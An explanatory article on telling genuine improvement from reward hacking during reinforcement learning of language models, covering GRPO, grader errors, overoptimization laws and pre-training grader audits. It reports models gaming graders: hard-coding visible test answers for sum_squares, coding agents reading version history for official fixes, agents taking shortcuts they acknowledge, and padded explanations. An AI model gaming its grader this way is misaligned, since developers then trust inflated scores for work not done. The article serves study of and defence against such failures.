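# Telling real improvement from reward hacking when reward rises steadily during reinforcement learning

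## Reward, graders and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers of large language models use it to make the models better at mathematics, programming and, increasingly, open-ended writing. During a run, they watch a plot of average reward against training steps and hope to see the reward rise.

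Reward can rise because of reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. The reward curve can rise smoothly whether the model has learned to write better programs or to write bad programs that pass a weak set of tests.

The policy is the model being trained, which assigns probabilities to outputs for each prompt. A rollout is one sampled attempt, including any reasoning and tool use. The grader is whatever assigns the reward, though many papers use the term "verifier".

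### One training step

HumanEval, a public set of short Python problems, includes one called sum_squares that is easy to get wrong. The task is to write a function that takes a list of integers, squares the entries at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, cubes the entries at any other position that is a multiple of four, leaves the rest unchanged and returns the total.

Suppose the policy answers this prompt 16 times. Each rollout contains a chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer) and then a program. The grader runs each program against some tests and gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Say four of the 16 programs pass every test.

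The algorithm then compares each score with the scores of the other attempts at the same prompt. The most common recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It gives each rollout an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

When four of 16 rollouts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. In the basic version, every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, including the reasoning text, even though the grader ran only the program. The update changes the policy's parameters to make tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable.

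The algorithm limits how far this goes in two ways. It clips the gain from changing any probability too much in one update, and it subtracts a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The penalty's weight and the model it measures from can vary. In the main training run of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the model it measured from with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty restrained recent movement more than total distance from the start.

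GRPO learns only from differences in reward within the group. If all 16 programs pass, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt on that step. In a mixed group, any program that passes scores above the average. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error, points out that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including programs it accepts by mistake.

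A real step covers many prompts. DeepSeek used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, 512 rollouts in all, and ran 10,400 steps. Averaging the reward over one step's rollouts gives one point on the reward curve. If 192 of 512 programs pass, that point is 0.375. The next step draws new rollouts from the slightly changed policy and adds another point. DeepSeek also gave a separate, equally weighted reward for formatting, so total reward in a run like that rises a little when the policy only learns to put its reasoning inside the right tags.

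### Kinds of grader, and two kinds of reward

Much of the current work uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each output. For mathematics, the program is usually an answer checker, which extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. For code, it is usually a test suite. Both err in characteristic ways, even though they look objective and easy to run. An answer checker tends to reject correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" where the reference has "1/2". A test suite tends to accept wrong programs, since it can only detect failures on the inputs it includes.

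Open-ended tasks such as essay writing have no answer key, so they need a different kind of grader. One option is a learned reward model, a network trained on comparisons between responses to predict which ones people (or another model) would prefer. Another is rubric-based reinforcement learning, in which a language model scores each output against written criteria. Model graders can also check mathematics against a reference answer, and they often lean towards accepting. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which researchers got language-model judges to approve a response consisting of a single colon.

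DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to hacking in large runs. For general helpfulness, it used a reward model it trained on 66,000 preference pairs, but it limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage. DeepSeek's plot of what can go wrong shows reward from the helpfulness model rising while performance on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls.

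Training maximises the proxy reward, which is the score the grader gives. The true reward is how well the output does the intended task, and it also changes during training. In most training runs nobody observes the true reward. If an exact measure of it were easy to compute, the developers would have used it as the grader.

An accepted error is an output that the grader accepts although it fails the intended task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines the hacked share as the fraction of accepted outputs that are accepted errors. Its formal analysis starts from the observation that training with a pass-or-fail grader maximises the probability of acceptance, and that a correct output and an accepted error add the same amount to that probability.

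### Same task, same score

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) built an environment with a deliberate loophole, trained small open models in it, then gave them HumanEval problems with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. In one problem, sum_squares, the two visible tests required an answer of 6 for the list [1, 2, 3] and 14 for [1, 4, 9]. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote a program that returns the required answer for each of those lists and 0 for anything else.

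If those two tests were the whole grader, a program that follows the specification would pass, and so would the one with the two memorised answers. A program that only adds up the list would also happen to pass, because neither test contains an entry that squaring or cubing would change.

| Program | Result on [1, 2, 3] | Result on [1, 4, 9] | Reward | Result on [2, 1, 1, 2] (correct: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
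| Follows the specification | 6 | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Returns memorised answers | 6 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Adds up the list | 6 | 14 | 1 | 6 |

Acceptance rises by the same amount whether training moves the policy from failing programs to the one that follows the specification, which is legitimate improvement, or to memorised answers, which is reward hacking.

The program that adds up the list is harder to classify. It is an accepted error, but it looks like a misreading of the instructions. Khalifa and colleagues found real cases like this. One of their models wrote a general algorithm for adding up overlapping periods of time, mishandled the overlaps, and passed all three visible tests because none of them exposed the mistake. They classed it as an ordinary bug and warn that passing visible tests while failing hidden ones does not by itself show hacking.

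### An honest mistake, a loophole and overfitting

When a lax grader passes an honest mistake, that is evidence about the grader but, at first, little evidence about training. A loophole is a feature of the task, environment or grader that lets an output earn reward without doing the task, and it matters once the policy can reach it often enough for training to reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi distinguish the two cases by whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. If a grader passes wrong answers at random, the policy can't learn to make those passes more likely, and the errors usually slow learning.

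Egashira and colleagues planted errors in the grader for controlled arithmetic tasks. When the grader wrongly rewarded the word "python", the policy's accuracy on single attempts ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean grader. When a planted error took effect only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, because the shortcut's reward was not high enough relative to the other rollouts in the group.

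Models can exploit loopholes that nobody planted deliberately. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that, early in training, coding agents used the version-control history in their working directory to look up the official fix for the bug they were supposed to repair. The repaired code may well work, but the policy practises finding an existing fix when the intended task was to produce one.

A shortcut can't explain a rise in acceptance if the grader's tests reject it. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual review of 700 rollouts from its trained model. Sixty contained a hacking pattern, mostly memorised sample answers, but 59 of those failed every hidden test, and the other one also contained a correct general algorithm.

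An honest mistake can become an exploited loophole during training. The first program that adds up the list may come from a misreading of the task. If training then raises the frequency of such programs from one rollout in 16 to 12 in 16, the policy is collecting reward through a gap in the tests, whatever caused the first one.

Overfitting to the training prompts involves no grader error at all. The policy sees the same problems repeatedly and gets better at those problems in particular, so its accepted outputs are correct but the skill fails to carry over to new ones. Khalifa and colleagues, for example, trained for five passes over their set of 4,000 arithmetic puzzles and kept 1,000 for validation. Fresh prompts scored by the same grader can expose overfitting. They do much less against hacking, because a trick that fools the grader on old problems will often fool it on new ones. (Khalifa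 and colleagues use the phrase "test-case overfitting" for bugs that happen to pass the visible tests, which is closer to the honest mistake.)

Researchers also disagree about when a whole run counts as reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition, for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires the optimised policy to end up with lower true reward than the base policy.

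In a hypothetical run, correct outputs rise from 30% to 50% of all rollouts, while wrong outputs that the grader accepts rise from zero to 20%. By that threshold no hacking has occurred, because the model has improved. Yet two in seven of the outputs the grader accepts are now wrong, and they account for 20 of the 40 points by which reward rose. Counting individual outputs is more useful for reading a reward curve, since improvement and hacking can easily happen in the same run.

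### Hacking without intent

Reward hacking doesn't require a model that intends to cheat. In the standard example, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

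DeepMind (2020) explains the same case through the reward itself, since rewarding targets made circling the optimal policy. Khalifa and colleagues make the equivalent point about language models: "No hidden agenda is required — only a loophole."

Language models sometimes acknowledge a shortcut in their own text and take it anyway. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks for agents, includes an analysis of 681 runs that two judges had both labelled as reward hacking. In 404 of them (59.3%), the agent's text identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. About four in ten runs lacked such a statement, so searching for one would miss many hacks. Whether an output is a hack depends on how it got its reward, and the GRPO update is computed the same way with or without an acknowledgement. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta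 and colleagues, 2026) found that telling five models not to hack text games with planted loopholes lowered the rate of hacking but did not bring it to zero.

### A steady climb

A slow rise in reward is less likely than a sudden jump to prompt someone to look, because it is what everyone was hoping for. *Reward mean drift*, a documentation page for an open-source training monitor, describes an alarm for this situation. By default, it ignores the first 50 steps, then warns if average reward moves in one direction for 50 steps in a row and by more than 0.1 in total. The alarm deliberately has no alert level above a warning, because the same drift could come from an exploit or from ordinary learning, and the detector cannot tell them apart. The page advises reading the outputs when the warning appears.

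Many climbs in reward would never trigger a check for sudden jumps. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 over 500 steps averages 0.0006 per step, while with 512 independent pass-or-fail rollouts per step, chance alone moves the average by about 0.02 from one step to the next. The unsmoothed curve would therefore go up and down throughout the climb. Someone looking at such a run several hundred steps in can tell that the grader accepts far more outputs than it used to, but not how many of the additional outputs actually do the task.

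## Why a rising reward fits both explanations

With a pass-or-fail grader, the average reward is the acceptance rate p, the fraction of outputs that the grader accepts. The hacked share q is the fraction of those accepted outputs that are wrong. If the grader accepts every correct output, correct outputs make up p(1 − q) of all outputs and accepted errors make up pq. Moya and colleagues build their analysis on this split. The reward curve plots only the sum of the two parts, which is p.

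Suppose acceptance rises from 0.40 to 0.70 in two runs that start from the same place.

| | Start of both runs | End of run A | End of run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, p | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hacked share, q | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Correct outputs, p(1 − q) | 0.38 | 0.665 | 0.35 |
| Accepted errors, pq | 0.02 | 0.035 | 0.35 |

The model in run A gets much better and the model in run B gets slightly worse, yet their reward curves can match at every step.

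The hacked share can grow while the model improves. With this rise in acceptance, the model ends up worse than it began only if the hacked share passes about 0.46.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Over a short stretch of training, the change in correctness has two parts:

change in correctness = (1 − q) × change in p − p × change in q

The first part is the gain from having more outputs accepted. The second is the loss as accepted outputs shift from correct ones to errors. Correctness therefore falls while reward rises whenever

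p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

At the start of run B, the hacked share q must rise by more than about 2.4 points to outweigh a one-point rise in acceptance p. Once p has reached 0.65 and q has reached 0.425, a rise in q of about 0.9 points is enough.

If p and q both rise linearly in run B, correctness rises from 0.38 to a peak of 0.40, when reward is about 0.52, and then falls to 0.35. An accurate audit a third of the way through would have found that the model had improved since the start.

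Moya and colleagues got the same range of outcomes in contextual bandits, toy problems in which a policy picks one response to each prompt from a fixed list. Every run began with an acceptance rate of two-thirds. Reward rose whether the hacked share started at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, but correctness rose throughout only at 0.1. At 0.3 it rose and then fell, and at 0.5 it fell from the start.

### Two forces that enlarge the hacked share

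To find out when q grows, Moya and colleagues sort outputs into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group they compute the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters would raise the log of that group's probability fastest. Call these directions s_G, s_H and s_N. If training follows the exact gradient of acceptance in very small steps, then

rate of change of log(q / (1 − q)) = p(1 − p) × [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

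The dot measures how much two directions agree, and the double bars give the length of a direction. The hacked share grows exactly when the sum in the square brackets is positive.

The second term, "hack bias", can't be negative. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted outputs, so a larger share moves the policy further towards errors.

The first term, "correctness-to-hack leakage", is positive when the change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct outputs. Suppose most rejected programs ignore the examples in the prompt. Training then makes the policy rely more on those examples, which makes correct programs more likely but may give an even larger boost to programs that memorise the examples. If most rejected programs instead ignore the written specification, learning to avoid them favours programs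 that follow it. Leakage is then negative and can outweigh the bias.

The rejected responses also affect whether correctness rises or falls. In one set of bandit runs, Moya and colleagues kept the starting acceptance rate and hacked share the same and changed only the features of the rejected responses. Correctness fell early, fell late or kept rising, depending on those features.

A rare exploit can also fade. For a policy with one prompt, three possible responses (one from each group) and a separate parameter for each response, under the formula the hacked share grows only if the accepted error is already more probable than the correct response. But language models use the same parameters for many outputs, so positive leakage can help a hack grow while it is still rare.

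The growth can look gradual because the formula describes the logarithm of the odds. If that logarithm rises at a constant rate, the hacked share takes about four-fifths as long to go from 0.5% to 5%, a gain of 4.5 percentage points, as it does to go from 5% to 50%, a gain of 45. Growth can also reinforce itself, since a larger q strengthens the bias and the policy then samples more of the errors that training will reward. But the directions change as the policy changes, so growth at one step doesn't guarantee growth at the next.

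The grading errors discussed so far are ones that particular outputs trigger reliably. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) instead models a grader that errs at random. It finds that wrong outputs die out if the grader accepts correct outputs at a higher rate than wrong ones, and take over if it accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate.

### How often the hacked share grows

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task with a planted loophole. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the grader checked only the last pair. Every prompt included a hint in which only the last pair was correct, so copying the hint earned the reward. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers.

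After 20 rounds of GRPO, average acceptance on test prompts had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. The share of accepted outputs that were wrong rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. Each measure moved in the same direction in all five repetitions. The experiment shows that reward can rise while correctness falls under ordinary training updates. It is weak evidence of how common this is, because the researchers had taught the model the hack beforehand and more than half of its accepted outputs were already wrong when GRPO began.

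An experiment where nobody planted the grader's weaknesses had a different result. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks from the public MBPP dataset. One group of runs used the original tests as the grader, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. The two groups were otherwise identical, and Zhang registered the main predictions in advance.

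In the main model family, the weak tests inflated training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the models trained on the stronger tests finished only 0.20 points ahead on held-out problems, with an upper bound of 0.75. The rate at which the weak tests accepted programs that the stronger tests reject was near its long-run level from the first steps. Over 400 steps, that rate stayed flat in two model families and declined in the third. Those runs look much more like run A than run B.

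The extra tests also have faults, so not every such program was wrong. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded cases in the main family and confirmed about 48% as real bugs. Zhang also found that the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, which suggests that the weak tests rewarded existing mistakes and that training did not teach the models new exploits. Zhang limits the claim to short tasks, small models and short runs.

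How often the model uses an exploit at the start of training, and how much reward the exploit brings, may explain part of the difference. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the loss of accuracy rose with the product of these two quantities. When the planted error rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, lower than with a clean grader but higher than after the collapse caused by the "python" error.

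### What the training record cannot settle

Moya and colleagues prove three limits on finding the hacked share by studying the run more closely. The record they assume contains every prompt, sampled output and grader verdict, as well as the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients, but it contains no judgement of correctness other than the grader's.

The first limit is that the training record cannot show whether any accepted outputs are wrong. The training algorithm never uses the true labels, so with the same random choices it samples the same outputs, gets the same rewards and makes the same updates whether every accepted output is correct or some are wrong. An alarm based only on this record must go off equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

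Knowing that some accepted outputs are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. To prove this second limit, Moya and colleagues take one possible labelling of the accepted outputs as correct or wrong, then swap every label. Both labellings fit the record, and both contain errors. A method that uses only the record can't distinguish the two labellings, and any answer it gives for an output is wrong under one of them. So under at least one labelling, its chance of error on that output is at least one half.

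The third limit is on selective control, meaning making accepted errors less frequent without making correct outputs less frequent. Under the swapped labels, an update that suppresses accepted errors suppresses correct outputs instead. No rule that uses only the record can therefore guarantee selective control under both labellings.

This limit also applies to the KL penalty, which restricts how far the policy moves from a reference policy but doesn't make it prefer correct outputs to accepted errors. If K is the average KL divergence from the reference policy, the rate of accepted errors can differ from the reference policy's rate by at most √(K/2). A divergence of 0.02 (in natural-log units) allows a change of up to 10 percentage points, and once the divergence reaches 2, the bound allows any change.

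More training data from the same grader doesn't help with any of this, because the two records stay identical however long they grow.

### Where the assumptions matter

These results assume that the grader stays fixed. Suppose the developers of the sum_squares task add the list [2, 1, 1, 2] to the tests halfway through a run. Both of the wrong programs that used to pass now fail. Rescoring the same outputs with the new test would reveal some of the accepted errors, because the new test carries information that the old grader lacked. Errors that pass the enlarged suite would remain hidden. (A change in the mix of prompts can also move acceptance without any change in the policy.)

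They also assume that the grader never rejects a correct output, but real graders do. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit which found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

Reward can also rise without improvement or hacking if the grader wrongly rejects some correct answers. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct throughout a run, but at first the grader rejects a fifth of the correct ones for their format. Reward starts at 0.40 and rises to 0.50 as the policy learns the expected format, though the policy has neither improved at mathematics nor hacked the grader. When the grader rejects correct answers, p(1 − q) includes only the correct outputs that it accepts. The three limits still hold, because allowing for wrongful rejections only adds to the labellings that fit the record.

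The growth formula holds only for exact, very small gradient steps, which real training doesn't take. The three limits don't depend on such steps and apply to any training procedure that gets its information about correctness only from the grader.

The most important assumption in practice is that nothing is known in advance about what a correct output looks like. The proofs cover every labelling that agrees with the grader, including absurd ones. In one such labelling for sum_squares, the program with memorised answers is correct and the program that follows the specification is wrong. The record includes the prompt, but the proofs assume no agreed meaning for its text.

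Anyone who knows what "cube the entries" means can reject that labelling, because a program that returns 0 for almost every list is wrong even though the grader gave it full reward. That knowledge comes from outside the grader's feedback, so the impossibility proofs no longer apply. Moya and colleagues note that their results rule out a guarantee across all labellings but still allow a monitor to succeed on a particular task.

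Reading a sample of outputs can reveal things that no analysis of the reward curve can, and so can hidden tests and other audits. Moya and colleagues also use audit labels to correct training. Readers still make mistakes, though, and some accepted errors are hard to spot.

### When the grader is a learned reward model

A learned reward model gives a graded score instead of a pass or fail, so p and q don't apply directly. The equivalent problem is a gap between the score and the true reward, which tends to widen as the policy changes.

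Reward models are usually trained on comparisons of outputs from an early version of the policy. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards outputs that score well, which may look less and less like the ones in those comparisons. This distribution shift can happen even when the prompts stay the same. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. The policy can then keep gaining reward by writing more after the extra text has stopped helping.

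*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurement of this effect. "Overoptimisation" means improving a proxy so far that the true objective suffers. Measuring it with people would have taken a very large number of human judgements, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and called its score the "gold" reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs with this model and kept 10% for validation. On the rest, they trained smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

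The experiments optimised the proxy reward with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward (measured as a gain over the start) followed these curves:

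best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β controls how strongly the gain bends downwards. The gold reward falls back to its starting level at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks under the first formula, and at about 7.4 times under the second. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000 and checked that it predicted results up to n = 60,000.

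Bigger proxy models gave a smaller β, so the gold reward curve bent downwards less. More comparison data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence as the 1.2-billion one. In this setup a KL penalty worked much like stopping early, since it didn't raise the gold reward reached at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may be sensitive to training settings.

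Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to outputs that have moved outside the range on which the proxy was trained. Independent, well-behaved noise in the proxy would not explain the fall, because optimising the gold reward plus such noise would waste some effort on the noise but still raise the gold reward. If the noise and the gold reward had equal variance, for example, half of each gain in proxy reward would be a gain in gold reward.

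Their experiment is limited because the gold reward is itself a model's score. It measures how far a proxy departs from its labels, but not any gap between those labels and what people want. The policies were also GPT-3 models, which the researchers thought too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

### What later work adds

The rise and fall also appears beyond the original setup. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgements of which output was better as the gold measure. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well. The general shape therefore has better support than the exact equation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026),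 a survey, describes the pattern as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) directly supports the distribution-shift explanation. Its method repeatedly makes the reward model more accurate on the current policy's outputs, without collecting new data. Policies trained this way reached a higher final reward, while standard training stalled early.

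*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a clean law for how much the amount of comparison data matters, which Gao and colleagues did not have. In this theory, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the divergence exceeds what the data can support, further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Data also has sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range tested in the paper, raises the square root of the logarithm by only about 40%.

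Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the predicted form fitted well. With the smallest proxy, it fitted only slightly better than a plain logarithm, explaining 99.2% of the variation against 99.0%. The experiments selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed policy and used no human labels, so the law still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

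Shifts in a model's outputs can affect other graders too. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based grader that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong outputs from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. They add that nobody has directly measured how much such shifts raise the rate of exploitable errors during reinforcement learning.

Training reward can also diverge from true correctness late in a run. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, which used a fine-tuned model as the judge, this happened at around step 450. In another, where a program checked answers to logic puzzles, it happened at about step 250.

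## Testing the grader before training

It is easiest to check a grader before training, by writing outputs of known quality, running the grader on them and comparing its scores with the scores the outputs deserve.

### Selection error and the signed gap

Suppose a model has to explain why a computer system blocked a request. The system recorded ten facts about the request, and two of them caused the block: the user had not logged in, and the file contained passwords. A good explanation cites those two facts and no others. The true reward is therefore the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of cited facts that mattered) with recall (the share of the facts that mattered which the answer cites):

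F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer that gets the decision itself wrong loses 0.5. The grader under test measures only recall.

| Output | What it contains | True reward | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Both causes and nothing else | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Partial | One cause | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Padded | All ten facts | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Wrong | One cause, but calls the request allowed | 0.17 | 0.50 |
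| Irrelevant | Two facts that made no difference | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Selection error is the probability that the grader scores the worse of two outputs higher, with a tie counted as half an error. It covers every pair with different true rewards. Five outputs make ten pairs. The grader scores the padded answer above the partial one, which is one error. It also gives equal scores to the padded and correct answers, and to the wrong and partial answers, which adds two half errors. The selection error is therefore 2/10, or 0.20. A grader that scored at random would get 0.50.

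The signed gap is the average of the grader's score minus the true reward. Here the scores add up to 3.00 and the true rewards to 2.17, so the signed gap is 0.83/5, or about +0.17. A grader is called optimistic if its gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

Selection error matters more than the signed gap for an algorithm like GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score. Adding 0.2 to every score would raise the signed gap by 0.2 but leave every advantage unchanged. If these five answers formed one group, however, the padded answer would get an advantage of +1.07 and the partial answer −0.27, so the update would favour the padded answer even though it is worse.

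When the grader gives only pass or fail and each output is either right or wrong, selection error is the average of the share of wrong outputs the grader accepts and the share of correct outputs it rejects. A test suite that accepts everything therefore has a selection error of 0.50.

### Seven graders with known faults

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) tested whether such measurements predict what happens in training. It used an access control task because a computer can work out the true reward exactly. An ordered list of rules determines whether an AI agent's action, such as sending an email, is allowed or blocked. Each action has ten features, including the user's role and the target domain, and the 124,416 possible combinations are few enough to check them all. The true reasons for a decision are the smallest sets of features that settle it whatever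 values the others take. The model explains the decision in a few sentences, and the exact grader computes an F1 score from the features the model cites, with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision.

The researchers then built seven graders, each with one fault, and ran them on constructed explanations for 60 cases. The explanations were of the five kinds in the example above, plus a sixth kind that stated only the decision. This required no model training.

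The outcome-only grader, which checks the decision and ignores the reasons, had a selection error of 0.504, because good and bad explanations can state the same decision. The sufficiency grader, which measures how fully the cited features determine the decision, had an error of 0.208. The full set of features always determines the decision, so padding an explanation with unnecessary features doesn't lower its score.

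Next, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each grader. The exact grader also scored every rollout without affecting training. The model started with a true reward of 0.731 on 96 held-out cases.

The table gives selection errors and signed gaps from a second test, which used the same access rules as training. Where the last column has two figures, each comes from a separate run.

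| Grader | Selection error | Signed gap | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Random errors in 5% of features | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Random errors in 15% of features | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors in 30% of features | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
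| Out-of-date rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Merged feature categories | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model extracting the reasons | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

### Four patterns in training

Training with the sufficiency grader led to padded explanations. In the first run, the grader's score ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. The explanations did not get longer, so a check on length would have missed the change. The recall-only grader also led to padding.

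The outcome-only grader saturated. Almost every rollout stated the right decision, so whole groups got the same score and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The grader's reward looked perfect while the true reward declined slightly.

The grader sometimes made random errors, treating a cited feature as missing or a missing one as cited. These errors diluted the useful signal without favouring any particular trick. At a 15% error rate per feature, the grader made at least one such error on about 80% of rollouts. Results also depended on the training recipe. An earlier, less stable recipe with the same error rate ended at a true reward of just 0.083, although that figure comes from only eight test cases.

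The last three graders in the table did little or no harm. Their scores were sometimes far from the truth, but they mostly ranked explanations correctly.

The prior test distinguishes most of these patterns. A low selection error predicts little harm. When the error is higher, a positive signed gap suggests padding and a negative one suggests dilution. To predict saturation, the researchers also need a short pilot run to measure how often rollouts in a group get different scores.

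They combined the measurements in a formula for damage, meaning the true reward lost compared with training on the exact grader:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with differing scores

The coefficient β was 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, close to the actual damage of 0.204. For the outcome-only run, it gives about 0.07, less than half the actual 0.158. The researchers fitted the coefficients after these runs, so a close match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

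Arunkumar and colleagues recommend leaning towards pessimism when a perfect grader isn't available. This advice calls for caution, because in their own table random errors in 30% of features caused a drop of 0.230, about as large as the drop from the sufficiency grader.

### What did not replicate

The researchers rebuilt the training code in different software and ran eight more configurations using two models. The sufficiency grader caused damage in all ten new comparisons, exceeding two standard errors in seven. Optimistic graders again did more damage for a given selection error, though the estimate of how much more was very imprecise.

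The size of the damage did not replicate. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new runs, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original ones. In the first new configuration, the original formula predicted damage of 0.311 for the sufficiency grader and 0.389 for the outcome-only grader, but the actual figures were 0.084 and 0.033. Differences in numerical precision and the number of trained parameters did not explain the gap. With one model, damage rose from negligible to 0.087 when training began from a better starting point, which suggests that a policy may need some competence before it can exploit the fault.

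The setting is also narrow. Every model had about 4 billion parameters or fewer, and several graders had only one run in the original experiment. The researchers also tried 14 real public access policies. The outcome-only grader again ranked outputs no better than chance, and the sufficiency grader was again optimistic. But the task was so easy that training taught the models little even with the exact grader, and the researchers could not distinguish any damage from zero. The study therefore supports testing a grader's rankings, but gives no reliable way to estimate the expected loss from a selection error.

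### Searching graders for bugs

Constructing outputs by hand covers only a few cases. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) borrows fuzzing from software testing, where many awkward inputs are generated automatically to find those that break a program. Ray wrote deliberately faulty graders for mathematics, software commands and short programs, then compared them with stricter versions on the same outputs.

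Testing repairs to a grader one at a time shows which ones matter. The faulty mathematics grader took the first number anywhere in the response as the answer, and accepted 100 of 120 wrong outputs. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut that to 28. Checking for contradictory answers changed nothing, and tightening the numerical tolerance made the grader reject the remaining 28.

The stricter graders accepted none of the wrong outputs, but that result covers only the cases Ray generated. A grader can also accept no wrong outputs because it can't process them. One existing tool accepted none of 80 faulty commands because it couldn't parse any of them, so its checks on their content were never tested. Ray therefore reports how many outputs a grader could process alongside its error rates. Stricter graders can also reject correct answers in unfamiliar formats, so the constructed set needs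 correct outputs in several formats.

### Audits of real test suites

Test suites for real software are harder to audit because nobody can list every correct program. Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 issues from Python projects. A model proposes a patch (a code change), which counts as a fix if it passes tests from the project. The benchmark is mainly for evaluation, but training sets such as SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym use the same kind of tests.

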